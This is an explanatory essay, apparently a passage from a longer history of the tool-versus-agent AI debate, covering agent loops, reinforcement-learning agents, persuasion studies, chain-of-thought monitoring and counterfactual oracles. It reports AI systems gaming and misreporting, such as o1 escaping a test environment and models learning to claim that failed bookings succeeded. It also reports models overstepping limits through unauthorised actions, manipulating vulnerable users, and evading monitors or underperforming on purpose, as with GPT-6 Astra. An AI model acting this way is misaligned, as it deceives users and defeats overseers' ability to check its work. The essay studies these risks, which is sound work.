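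AI can take over more and more of the research tasks, which makes the technology improve faster and faster. The improvement comes from the whole system of developers, tools and services, so no single program has to rewrite itself. Eventually people could order almost any service, including the development of a new one. Drexler called this Comprehensive AI Services, and argued that a system able to develop any service would already amount to general intelligence. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), his slides for a workshop in Puerto Rico, he called the model "Mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive".

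His example of a safe service was translation. A superintelligent translator might know a lot about psychology, history and engineering, because all of it helps in choosing the right word, but its task is only to turn one text into another. If its developers optimise it for quality and efficiency, it will use all its computing on the text, because using any on something else would make it less efficient.

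This is a good answer to the argument from Omohundro's chess robot, which has a reason to stop people from switching it off because it could then play no more games. A translator whose task is only to translate the current page has no such reason, however intelligent it is. Drexler thought that such drives came from goals with no limit in time or scope, and that most services did not need goals like that.

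Planning is harder to limit than translation. Drexler proposed dividing a large design problem into separate tasks, with people guiding the work. He also argued that an adviser can look for good results without trying to get its advice accepted. In the malaria example, one program might score each plan by how many people would fall ill *if* the ministry adopted it. That score does not reward the program for persuading the ministry. Another might score each report by how many people actually fall ill after the ministry reads it, which rewards writing whatever will make the ministry act. Karnofsky's definition of a tool did not make clear which kind he meant. Drexler warned that competition might still favour systems that tell clients what they want to hear.

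He also answered the economic argument. He accepted that people may hand quick tactical decisions to machines in markets and on battlefields, where reaction time is valuable. But strategic decisions have higher stakes and allow more time, and people can evaluate the advice, so he saw much less reason to give up control of them.

This distinction is useful, but the two kinds of decision can overlap. If a shop lets software set each price, choose each supplier and answer each complaint, the software may be deciding the shop's strategy even though nobody assigned it that task. Strategic decisions could also become urgent if a rival starts making them in minutes.

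Drexler expected people to want some agents that plan and act, and he warned that advanced services could help someone build a dangerous one. But he claimed that agents would be optional, because a set of services could do everything valuable that they could. Richard Ngo, who later debated Yudkowsky, had discussed the model with Drexler several times. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Ngo called the ideas important but was sceptical about many of the conclusions.

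### Language models with a loop around them

OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report. GPT-2 and its successor GPT-3 were language models, which learn by predicting the next word, or part of a word, in an enormous collection of text. They produced only text, so they were closer to Karnofsky's tool than to the Institute's picture of an agent. They also learned a great deal about the world from data they had no part in choosing, which counts against a strong version of Gwern's argument about learning.

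The language models also differed from the machine Karnofsky had described. Nobody had written a function to score their plans, and no display showed how they had reached an answer. They could also imitate agents, because they learned from the writing of people, who have goals. Gwern wrote that he had considered the danger of agent-like planning inside a tool mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3 could imitate an agent.

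OpenAI then trained its models to be more helpful by having people rate their answers. This weakened another feature of Karnofsky's tool proposal, in which the program scored plans but not the wording of its report. Training on ratings rewards a model for wording that people like, and Gwern noted that raters easily fall for answers that are fluent but wrong. The newspaper's program in the bank example had the same fault when it chose whichever report readers would rate most highly.

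Programmers soon tried to make language models act. According to Gwern, it took only a few weeks in 2020 for someone to connect GPT-3 to a computer's command line and try to make it run by itself. The best-known attempt was AutoGPT, which appeared in March 2023, shortly after GPT-4. It worked roughly as follows:

1. The user types in a goal, such as researching the market for a new product.
2. The program sends GPT-4 the goal, a list of available commands and a record of what has happened so far, and asks for the next command.
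3. It carries out that command, which might be to search the web or save a file.
4. It adds the result to the record and goes back to step 2.

This is almost exactly the master program that Tallinn had described, since the loop is simple and the language model supplies the intelligence. By default, users had to approve each command, but AutoGPT also had a "continuous mode" that ran commands without approval.

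AutoGPT often got stuck or repeated the same steps, partly because one mistake can ruin a long task. If a task has 20 steps and the program can't recover from a mistake, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish the task only 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it will finish 82% of the time. So a model can be very good at answering single questions and still be nearly useless as an agent, but a modest improvement in its reliability at each step can make it useful.

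Karnofsky had expected reasonable people to find such a connection neither easy nor tempting. In 2023 it was easy to make and many programmers were tempted, though it was hard to get useful work out of the result. But Karnofsky was talking about a machine that could predict the world far better than people can. Programmers could reasonably think GPT-4 in a loop was too weak to do much damage, which fits his expectation that people would let software act when they were confident it was safe.

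### Training models to act

Developers then began to train models for this kind of work directly, using reinforcement learning. To teach a model to repair software, for example, they give it a faulty program and a set of tests. The model reads files, edits them and runs commands, perhaps dozens of times. The training then makes the model more likely to take similar steps in future if the program passes the tests, and less likely if it fails. The industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) wrote in January that major gains in ability were coming from more computing power for reinforcement learning, although developers were still improving the earlier stage of training on text.

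Karnofsky had said in 2016 that reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool, and programming shows one reason why. A computer can check thousands of times a day whether a program passes its tests. It is much harder to check whether a person has understood an explanation and made a better decision because of it.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that training AIs to be more effective makes them more driven and more like agents, and that engineers can't make them docile just by wanting them to be. One of their examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which they say escaped its test environment to fix some broken tests.

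That incident suggests that a model good at completing tasks may also find ways around obstacles its developers expected to hold. It does not show that every effective AI will become an agent, because OpenAI was training the model to solve problems. A simpler explanation for the trend, given on the same page, is that AI companies are trying to build agents because their users want them. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had taken unauthorised actions against other organisations' computers.

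### How long an agent can work alone

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks that models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then has the model attempt the same ones. The model's "time horizon" is the task length, in human working time, at which it has a 50% chance of success. The first four figures below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and the last from its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026).

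| Model | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Released February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Released November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

From the first row to the last, the horizon grew at least 274-fold, which is about eight doublings in three years. The exact pace is uncertain. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, so the January values are somewhat too high. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks.

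A model with a 16-hour horizon still fails half of the tasks of that length, and an office may not be able to check its work as easily as METR can, so the horizon does not mean that the model can work for two days without supervision. The figures help explain why AutoGPT disappointed people and later agents did not. A three-minute task is hardly worth handing over if the result takes two minutes to check, but a two-day task can be, even if the agent often fails.

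### How Anthropic uses agents

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has studied how agents changed its employees' work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. As the agents spread, the company produced more code per person, closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts. Wilmers and colleagues also followed individual employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools.

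The agents produced more than people could read. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck, which is consistent with Gwern's use of Amdahl's law. Employees responded by building tools that showed what the agents were doing and by monitoring groups of agents. Hiring managers gave more weight to autonomy and judgment relative to technical expertise.

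Karnofsky expected people to stop reviewing a step once experience showed that it worked as intended. At Anthropic, the volume of work gives staff another reason to stop, even without that experience. Anthropic is not a typical company, though, because it sells the agents and its staff know them unusually well. The ratio of six to one also measures how much the agents run rather than how much of the work they do, since an hour of an agent's time is not equivalent to an hour of a person's.

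### Present products in Bostrom's scheme

Bostrom meant his categories mainly for superintelligent systems, but they can also describe the AI products people use now. These products differ mainly in how much they do before a person gets to make a decision.

| Product | What it does | Closest type |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model with no access to other software | Answers a question, then waits | Oracle |
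| Coding agent | Carries out an instruction to change a program, then waits | Genie |
| Long-running agent with one large assignment | Works for hours or days, choosing the steps itself | Genie |
| Long-running agent with a standing assignment | Looks for work within a broad aim and starts it unasked | Between a genie and a sovereign |

A language model trained only to predict text is closer to Bostrom's fourth type, the tool, because its developers did not design it to pursue a goal. A chat model is harder to classify because its developers have trained it to be helpful, but it still only answers questions, like an oracle, and Bostrom's oracles could be tools or agents.

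A coding agent that shows its plan before it starts is like Bostrom's genie with a preview. It is still a genie if it works for two days on one instruction, because Bostrom's definition doesn't depend on the number of decisions per command. But that number matters a great deal to anyone supervising the work, since the agent may make thousands of decisions that nobody sees.

In October 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #191* described Claude Duet as Anthropic's answer to other "proactive agents" such as Muse and Dot. Like a sovereign, a proactive agent acts without waiting for a command. But an assistant that watches someone's calendar has a much narrower aim than Bostrom's sovereigns, and its owner can cancel it.

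One model can appear in several rows of the table. Claude Duet runs on Opus 5.5, a general model that people can also ask questions directly. Bostrom argued that oracles and genies could each stand in for the other, and in current products they often differ only in the software around the model and the permissions the user has granted. A company can therefore change the type of system it uses without changing the model.

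### Looking back at the forecasts

In 2021 Gwern thought his case against tools basically still stood, and he cited military drones as part of the evidence. The American armed forces had promised for years never to use fully autonomous ones, but by 2019, according to Gwern, Pentagon papers had begun to discuss autonomous weapons that people could only audit afterwards. He said in 2021 that autonomous drones might already be killing people in Libya. He had also come to think that the line between tools and agents was much less clear than either side had supposed. After GPT-3, he saw agency as something that tends to appear in any capable system and is hard to keep out, rather than something engineers have to add.

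Opinion was still divided in 2023. In a discussion among effective altruists that year, one person thought both sides had been fairly wrong. AI was much more general than Karnofsky's side would have predicted, but it hardly behaved like an agent. This surprised the commenter, who had expected such broad abilities to require agency. Another person replied that developers were heading for agents by default and would avoid them only if they coordinated to do so, as some later proposals recommend. This forecast would be very wrong, the second person said, if in five years the leading systems were still basically autocomplete, unable to take a long series of actions without a person, and nobody had coordinated to cause this. The five years are not over, but models can already carry out long series of actions, so the second person's forecast has been more accurate on that point.

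Drexler also revised part of his view in 2023. He had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, but a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He acknowledged that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and now considered it likely that people would build them. He still saw no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent was more valuable than a group of systems with limited tasks, and pointed out that most practical applications used a general model for a specific job.

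Karnofsky had changed his mind long before any of this. In a personal document that he posted in 2016 and summarised on the Open Philanthropy blog, he attributed the change mostly to what he had learned about experts. He moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on machine learning. He gathered that many of their colleagues were uninterested in the Institute's concerns, or reluctant to discuss them for fear of seeming unserious, but did not necessarily have a concrete reason to dismiss them.

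The reaction to Bostrom's book surprised Karnofsky most. He had skimmed it before it came out, thought its message was very similar to the Institute's, and would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or attack it. Instead it received a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that giving AI the right values was a real problem. Karnofsky also noticed that no AI researcher was using anything like his distinction between tools and agents to dismiss the risk. By early 2015 he believed the risk was real.

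Karnofsky had suspected that experts had good reasons for their lack of interest, and that the tool idea might be one of them. Their failure to use this argument is weak evidence that it is wrong, but their silence removed one of his reasons for thinking the idea so important. The growth of reinforcement learning gave him a more direct reason for doubt. He said he had always recognised that agents might be easier to build than tools and that AI might be opaque, but his intuition had been that both were unlikely. In his shorter account, he added that he was not certain he had been right to change his mind.

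His later work has concentrated on making powerful AI safe, whatever form it takes. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he argued that AIs could be dangerous without being smarter than people. If the world had enough computers to run tens or hundreds of billions of human-level AIs, those AIs could do most of the world's thinking. His plan for this risk had four parts: research on giving AI the right goals, standards and monitoring, a successful and careful AI company, and information security. Two of these resemble his 2012 suggestion that the best response to people who wanted to build unsafe agents was security measures to stop them.

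By August 2025 Karnofsky was a member of the technical staff at Anthropic, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking (2025). In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he said AI safety work used to consist mostly of theory and persuasion, with little feedback, but this had completely reversed. He listed 39 projects he wanted people to take on. In 2012 he had complained that the Institute was working on theory before there was anything to test, and he now thought there were plenty of practical projects with clear goals.

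## Evidence on whether human review makes AI advice safe, 2022 to 2026

Karnofsky thought a tool would be safe because a person would read its advice and reject anything bad. For that to work, the program must interpret the request correctly, have no reason to mislead the reader, and show how it reached its answer. The reader must also be able to tell good answers from bad ones. Yudkowsky's June 2012 reply raised doubts about all of this, but neither man had a system to test it on. Researchers have had one since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

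### Understanding a request

In 2012 Yudkowsky called the part of Karnofsky's program that understands what the user wants "magical", because nobody knew how to build it. Language models can now infer what users want well enough for most everyday requests. If someone asks a chat model how to get their mother out of a burning building, it recommends calling the fire brigade, whereas the Outcome Pump in Yudkowsky's 2007 essay got the mother out by blowing up the gas main.

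GPT-4 seemed to follow directions and stay within moral limits pretty well, and people argued over whether this refuted the early worry. Some asked whether Yudkowsky, Soares and their MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger should now think it easier to give an AI good values. Matthew Barnett tried to clarify this ongoing debate in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He added a note at the top of his post saying that he did *not* mean MIRI had expected AIs to fail to understand human values, but some readers misunderstood him anyway, and others corrected them.

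He did claim that human values are easier to specify than people had thought, because an approximate version is fairly simple and GPT-4 already contains one. One reader explained that in 2007 people thought only a superintelligence could extract human values in a form programmers could use, which was no help because a superintelligence would kill everyone first. By 2023 a language model could supply an approximation. A developer could therefore ask the model how good each outcome was and use its answers as the score, instead of writing a formula by hand. In the flu example, such a model would probably take off points for closing the schools even if the mayor hadn't thought to include that penalty.

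The usual reply is that an AI can know what people want without wanting it. Yudkowsky made this distinction in a note he added to his 2007 essay in May 2024, and Barnett accepted it. The reply has less force against Karnofsky's original design, which isn't supposed to want anything and needs only the right score. But a chat model has no separate score that a developer can inspect, and its training may reward it for something other than using what it knows.

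One participant raised another objection that also applies to tools, arguing that the harder a program searches, the more exact its objective has to be. A model that almost always rates plans as people would can still put the few it misjudges at the top of a long list, like the ten harmful plans in a million. Someone else pointed out that reality corrects false beliefs but not bad preferences. A traffic jam will eventually expose a program's wrong traffic forecast, but if its objective gives too little weight to fishing villages, the wetlands will drain exactly as it predicted and the outcome won't correct the objective.

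Barnett's evidence was GPT-4's behaviour in ordinary use, which doesn't involve searching through a million plans. This is good evidence against the complaint that nobody could build a program that understands a request, but much weaker evidence about whether that understanding would persist under a powerful search.

### Training on thumbs-up

Karnofsky saw no reason for a tool to deceive anyone, because the program he described did not select words for their effect on the user. Developers give up this protection when they train a model on users' reactions.

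OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. Four days later, the company announced in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had withdrawn the update, which it called "overly flattering or agreeable". OpenAI trains its models partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It said in the announcement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

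This flattery was blatant enough for OpenAI to notice within a week. An experiment from the previous year suggests that a more selective kind would be harder to catch. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models as follows:

1. The model talks to simulated users, played by another language model.
2. Each simulated user gives the conversation a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down.
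3. The training makes answers like the popular ones more likely and answers like the unpopular ones less likely.
4. The new model talks to more users, and the process repeats.

The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of further training. In one set of conversations, the user wanted to book a ticket, and the booking software returned an error that only the model could see. Users gave poor ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. In another set, users talked to the model as they would to a therapist and said they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing. These users liked encouragement, so the model learned to encourage them.

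Few real people would reward a therapist for that, so Williams and colleagues also tried a mixture in which only 2% of users did. The model learned to recognise those users from details about their character. It encouraged them and gave the other 98% appropriate advice. This somewhat supports the reply to Barnett, since the model could still give good advice but did not give it to users who rewarded something else.

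The fault is also difficult for a reviewer to find because few users are vulnerable. Someone who reads 20 of these conversations at random has about a two-in-three chance of seeing no vulnerable user. The trained model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the data, but it improved the test scores, which could have given a developer false confidence.

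Williams and colleagues used only simulated users and admitted that some were unrealistic. The largest model they tried had 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A company that uses paid raters also has some protection, because the model usually has no information about the rater and so can't target that person's weaknesses. The GPT-4o episode is evidence that the basic problem occurs with real users, though in a milder form.

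OpenAI said it would fix the problem by giving much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This might help, since people often regret advice that pleased them at first. But some researchers expect manipulation to get worse when a model is optimized for users' later reactions, because it has more chances to influence them. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm, but their training was too unstable at that length to settle the question.

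### How persuasive AI can be

If a model's training or its owner's instructions led it to mislead someone, the danger would depend on how well it could persuade them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured AI's persuasiveness in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text, typically for 14 minutes, with an AI or a person who argued for the proposal, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was an AI or a person. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human persuaders included ordinary people, the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants, and professional canvassers from a fundraising company.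 Another 56 were debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
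| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters spend eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This brought them up to 9.7 points, but the AI was still about four points ahead. The AI normally wrote 294 words in under a second. Its lead disappeared only when the researchers limited it to the debaters' message length and speed, about 55 words after a wait of about a minute and a half.

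The AI's main advantage seems to have been the amount of information it gave. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far people changed their minds, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants hardly noticed false claims, as the share of a partner's claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with their sense that the partner had lied or made things up.

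This is a problem for a reviewer who judges a plan by how convincing the report is. It also suggests limiting how much the program can write and how fast, an easy precaution that would only reduce its influence to the level of a debating champion.

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong imagined that a tool might find a plan so seductive that its readers felt compelled to choose it. The experiments point to a more ordinary danger, that a model can persuade people by giving them a lot of facts. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which reviews earlier research, reports that the factual richness of a model's answers mattered more to persuasion than the model's size or how well it tailored the answers to the reader, though studies disagree about tailoring. Karnofsky had doubted that a program could predict individual people very precisely. He may have been right, but a program that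 can change people's minds with facts doesn't need to predict them precisely.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

These effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable. The fading matters for politics, but it is less reassuring about human review, because the persuasion only has to last until the reviewer approves the plan.

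Professional reviewers might be harder to persuade than these participants, who were taking paid online surveys. The AI's lead was slightly smaller among participants who already knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. The researchers also told the AIs to persuade people, so the experiments measure how well the models can persuade when asked, not how often they try to unprompted.

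### Reasoning that people can read

By 2016 Karnofsky doubted that people could follow the reasoning of deep learning systems. But many recent models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. It looks far more readable than Deep Blue's tree of billions of moves. A health ministry official could check it for any mention of the fishing villages.

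The official would learn less from the written steps if the model had reached its answer in some other way. A chain of thought is "faithful" if the written steps match the process that produced the answer. Nobody can yet observe that process directly, so researchers look for contradictions. For example, they might ask a model whether the Danube is longer than the Rhine and, separately, whether the Rhine is longer than the Danube. If it answers yes both times and gives sensible-looking reasons, at least one set of reasons can't be what decided the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models trained to think at length before answering are more faithful than others, but not entirely.

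Another test changes the reasoning itself. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments on Anthropic's Claude models in which researchers shortened the reasoning, inserted mistakes or reworded it. If the model gives the same answer despite an inserted mistake, it probably wasn't relying on that step. The paper also describes a comparison where three reasoning models were much more faithful than similar models without reasoning training, but the comparison used only one kind of misleading hint on one set of multiple-choice questions. Even reasoning that appears faithful can be hard to monitor, because the model may leave out a fact the reviewer needs.

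Williams and colleagues found that when they let their trained models reason before answering, the models almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Training on ratings, without any written reasoning, had changed the models' answers, and their explanations had changed to fit. A reviewer reading those explanations would have seen what looked like a therapist's concern for the user.

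In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to do badly on purpose in an evaluation, it could avoid detection. It could also sometimes get past OpenAI's monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. The company had not seen the model hide secret messages in ordinary-looking text. Astra's safety documentation, as quoted by Gizmodo, describes "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models".

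OpenAI pointed out that these results came largely from tests in which people instructed the model to evade monitoring. Astra behaved better than Sol on OpenAI's other measures. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is encouraging, but if the flagging depended partly on the chain of thought, a model whose chain of thought revealed less would also receive fewer flags.

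Astra uses a "looped" design, which passes information through the same layers of the network several times, so it can do more of its work without producing text. Fortune (2026) reported that several outside safety researchers feared other companies would copy this design and take it further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. They were less worried about Astra itself, and did not necessarily blame the design for making it harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard.

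Readable reasoning therefore exists, and there is more of it than one would expect from Yudkowsky's Deep Blue example. But it depends on choices developers make for other reasons, such as speed and cost, so reviewers can't count on the next model having it.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

A reader who can check the answer doesn't need to trust the reasoning behind it. This should work best in mathematics, where a proof can be extremely hard to find but much easier to verify.

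On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most written by a model it had not released. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 families. Each result took, on average, computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI had published ten results two months earlier in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

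About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). People have to check the rest by reading them, and they soon found mistakes. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three papers in less than 24 hours. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected two related papers, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some of the proofs without a Lean version would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

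If one mathematician spent a week on each manuscript, reading them all would take nearly 14 years, and some may take longer than a week. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior mathematician looked up the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. He said that if he had received it as a journal editor, it would have gone "straight into the bin". In February, OpenAI had written in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of research-level proofs was hard to establish without expert review.

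Sutherland also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems that the model had failed to solve, to help reviewers judge how suspicious to be. Suppose, for illustration, that the model solved 350 of the 4,000 problems and wrote a convincing but false proof for one in 100 of the others. About 36 of its 386 apparent solutions, or nearly one in ten, would then be false. If it wrote false proofs for only one in 1,000 of the others, about one apparent solution in 100 would be false. Reviewers who saw only the list of successes could not tell which of these rates was right.

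A Lean version removes most of this worry, but someone still has to check that the formal statement means what people think it means. In September the same model had produced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids. Mint reports that finding the solution took about 88 hours, and translating it into Lean and verifying it took another 17. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean proof did not match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thought the Lean code probably did contain a correct solution, just not the one in the paper. OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs. In that case, anyone reading the paper to learn why the result was true was studying a proof the computer had not checked.

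A claim can also be wrong when every proof behind it is correct. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a collection named after the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had only found existing solutions. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, said that "open" on the site meant only that he did not know of a solution.

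### Where checking is cheap

Checking a protein takes longer than running Lean, but the result can be just as clear. When Yudkowsky used a protein as his example of an answer people must take on trust, biologists already had a way to test predictions about how proteins fold. Every two years since 1994, teams in a contest called CASP have predicted the shapes of proteins that laboratories have measured but not yet published. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won in 2020, and many of its predictions were about as accurate as the measurements. Biologists could trust it without understanding how it worked because they had compared its predictions with the measured shapes, although a protein meant as a cancer treatment would still need years of trials.

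The table compares several kinds of advice by how people can check them.

| Advice | How people can check it | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| A proof in Lean | A computer checks every step | Whether the formal statement is the right one |
| A repair to a program | Run tests | Faults that the tests don't cover |
| The shape of a protein | Measure it in a laboratory | Whether it is safe or useful as a drug |
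| A proof in ordinary prose | Experts read it, perhaps for months | A mistake such as a wrong sign |
| A plan to end malaria | Try it in one province and wait | Harm that appears late or only on a national scale |
| Advice on how to vote | Read the arguments and look up the facts | False claims among dozens of true ones |

For the first three, people can reject a bad answer without knowing why the model gave it, so Karnofsky's proposal works much as he hoped. Yudkowsky's doubts apply more to the last two. A ministry can't find out whether the plan it rejected would have been better, and its officials may have read only a summary the model wrote. They would have to rely on the model's honesty or its written reasoning, and training on ratings can weaken both.

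A ministry could use a second model as a reviewer, since a model can read thousands of pages without tiring. Williams and colleagues tried something similar during training. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations that seemed harmful, so that their own model would not learn from them. This often helped when the harm was obvious, as with encouragement to take drugs. In the booking conversations, the filtering stopped their model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. But the model learned instead to talk people out of travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather, and GPT-4o-mini often failed to remove those conversations.

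## Later designs for AI that predicts without acting, 2017 to 2026

A program is easier to review if it has nothing to gain by misleading people. Karnofsky expected any tool to meet this condition, but the models that Williams and colleagues trained on users' ratings did not. Since 2017, several researchers have tried to design a predictor whose training never rewards it for how its answers affect readers.

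### Answers that nobody reads

Stuart Armstrong, who had studied oracles with Bostrom, developed one such design with Xavier O'Rourke of the Australian National University. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, made deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Their oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, tries only to maximise its reward, and can always find at least one answer that would lead people to release it. They called their solution the counterfactual oracle, because it forecasts what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. It works as follows:

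1. Someone asks about a quantity that people can measure later, such as a company's profit next year, and the oracle writes down its answer.
2. A random process occasionally hides the answer, perhaps once in 100 questions.
3. If the process hides the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits for the real figure and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.
4. Otherwise, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

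The reward is R = I × S(F, o), where F is the real figure, o is the oracle's answer, and I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people read it. S is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the value they actually expect. Armstrong and O'Rourke used this family of rules:

S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) × g′(o)

Here g is any smooth function that curves upwards, and g′ is its slope. If g(o) = o², the score is F² − (F − o)². An oracle whose answers people read could raise this score just by pushing up F. When nobody reads the answer, the oracle can't affect F, so it can raise its score only by reducing the error, F − o.

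Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a forecast, investors and customers reacted to it, and the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. The table shows a company that would have made a profit of 6 if nobody had read the forecast. The experiment tested only the case in the first row, but the second row follows from the same formula.

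| When the designers score the forecast | Best forecast | Profit once people have read it |
|---|---|---|
| Only when nobody reads it | 6 | 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 |
| After people have read it, by its error | 10.5 | 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5 |

The network's error fell to zero on the hidden answers but not on the published ones, because publishing an otherwise correct forecast raised the profit to 30% above the forecast. The counterfactual oracle could therefore be hard to sell, since it would give a worse answer than an ordinary oracle to a customer who wants to know what will happen after publication.

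The gap is an advantage when the forecast is a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want a forecast that helps them prevent what it predicts. The counterfactual oracle gives them the information they need by describing what would happen if nobody received the warning.

The design answers Yudkowsky's 2012 objection that a program might make its own forecast come true, as in the story of the sick man. In the example of the shaky bank, the oracle would report a 20% chance of failure, the figure that applies if the newspaper prints nothing, and it would gain nothing by starting a run. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion by mapping causes and effects, since nothing that happens in the world where people read the answer affects the oracle's reward. The design removes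 the oracle's reason to cause harm, but its answer could still cause harm by accident if depositors panic on reading "20%".

It also works only for some questions. An answer to "Will this treatment work?" is useful only if people will test the treatment even when the answer is hidden. They must not ask a second oracle the same question when the first oracle's answer is hidden, because the first would then forecast a world in which they had read the second one's reply. The automatic scoring system must also be impossible to manipulate. The oracle learns only from hidden answers, so if one in 100 is hidden, it needs 500,000 questions to learn from 5,000. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which answers are hidden only inside the imagined world the program uses for planning.

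For Karnofsky's purposes, the main drawback of a counterfactual oracle is that it can't learn to invent plans, because people can't try out a plan they haven't read. Armstrong and O'Rourke offered a different design for advice, the low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a list of answers that people already believe are safe. If the list contains research projects, people could fund the one the oracle picks and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. This oracle does gain from influencing the world, but only through the items on the list.

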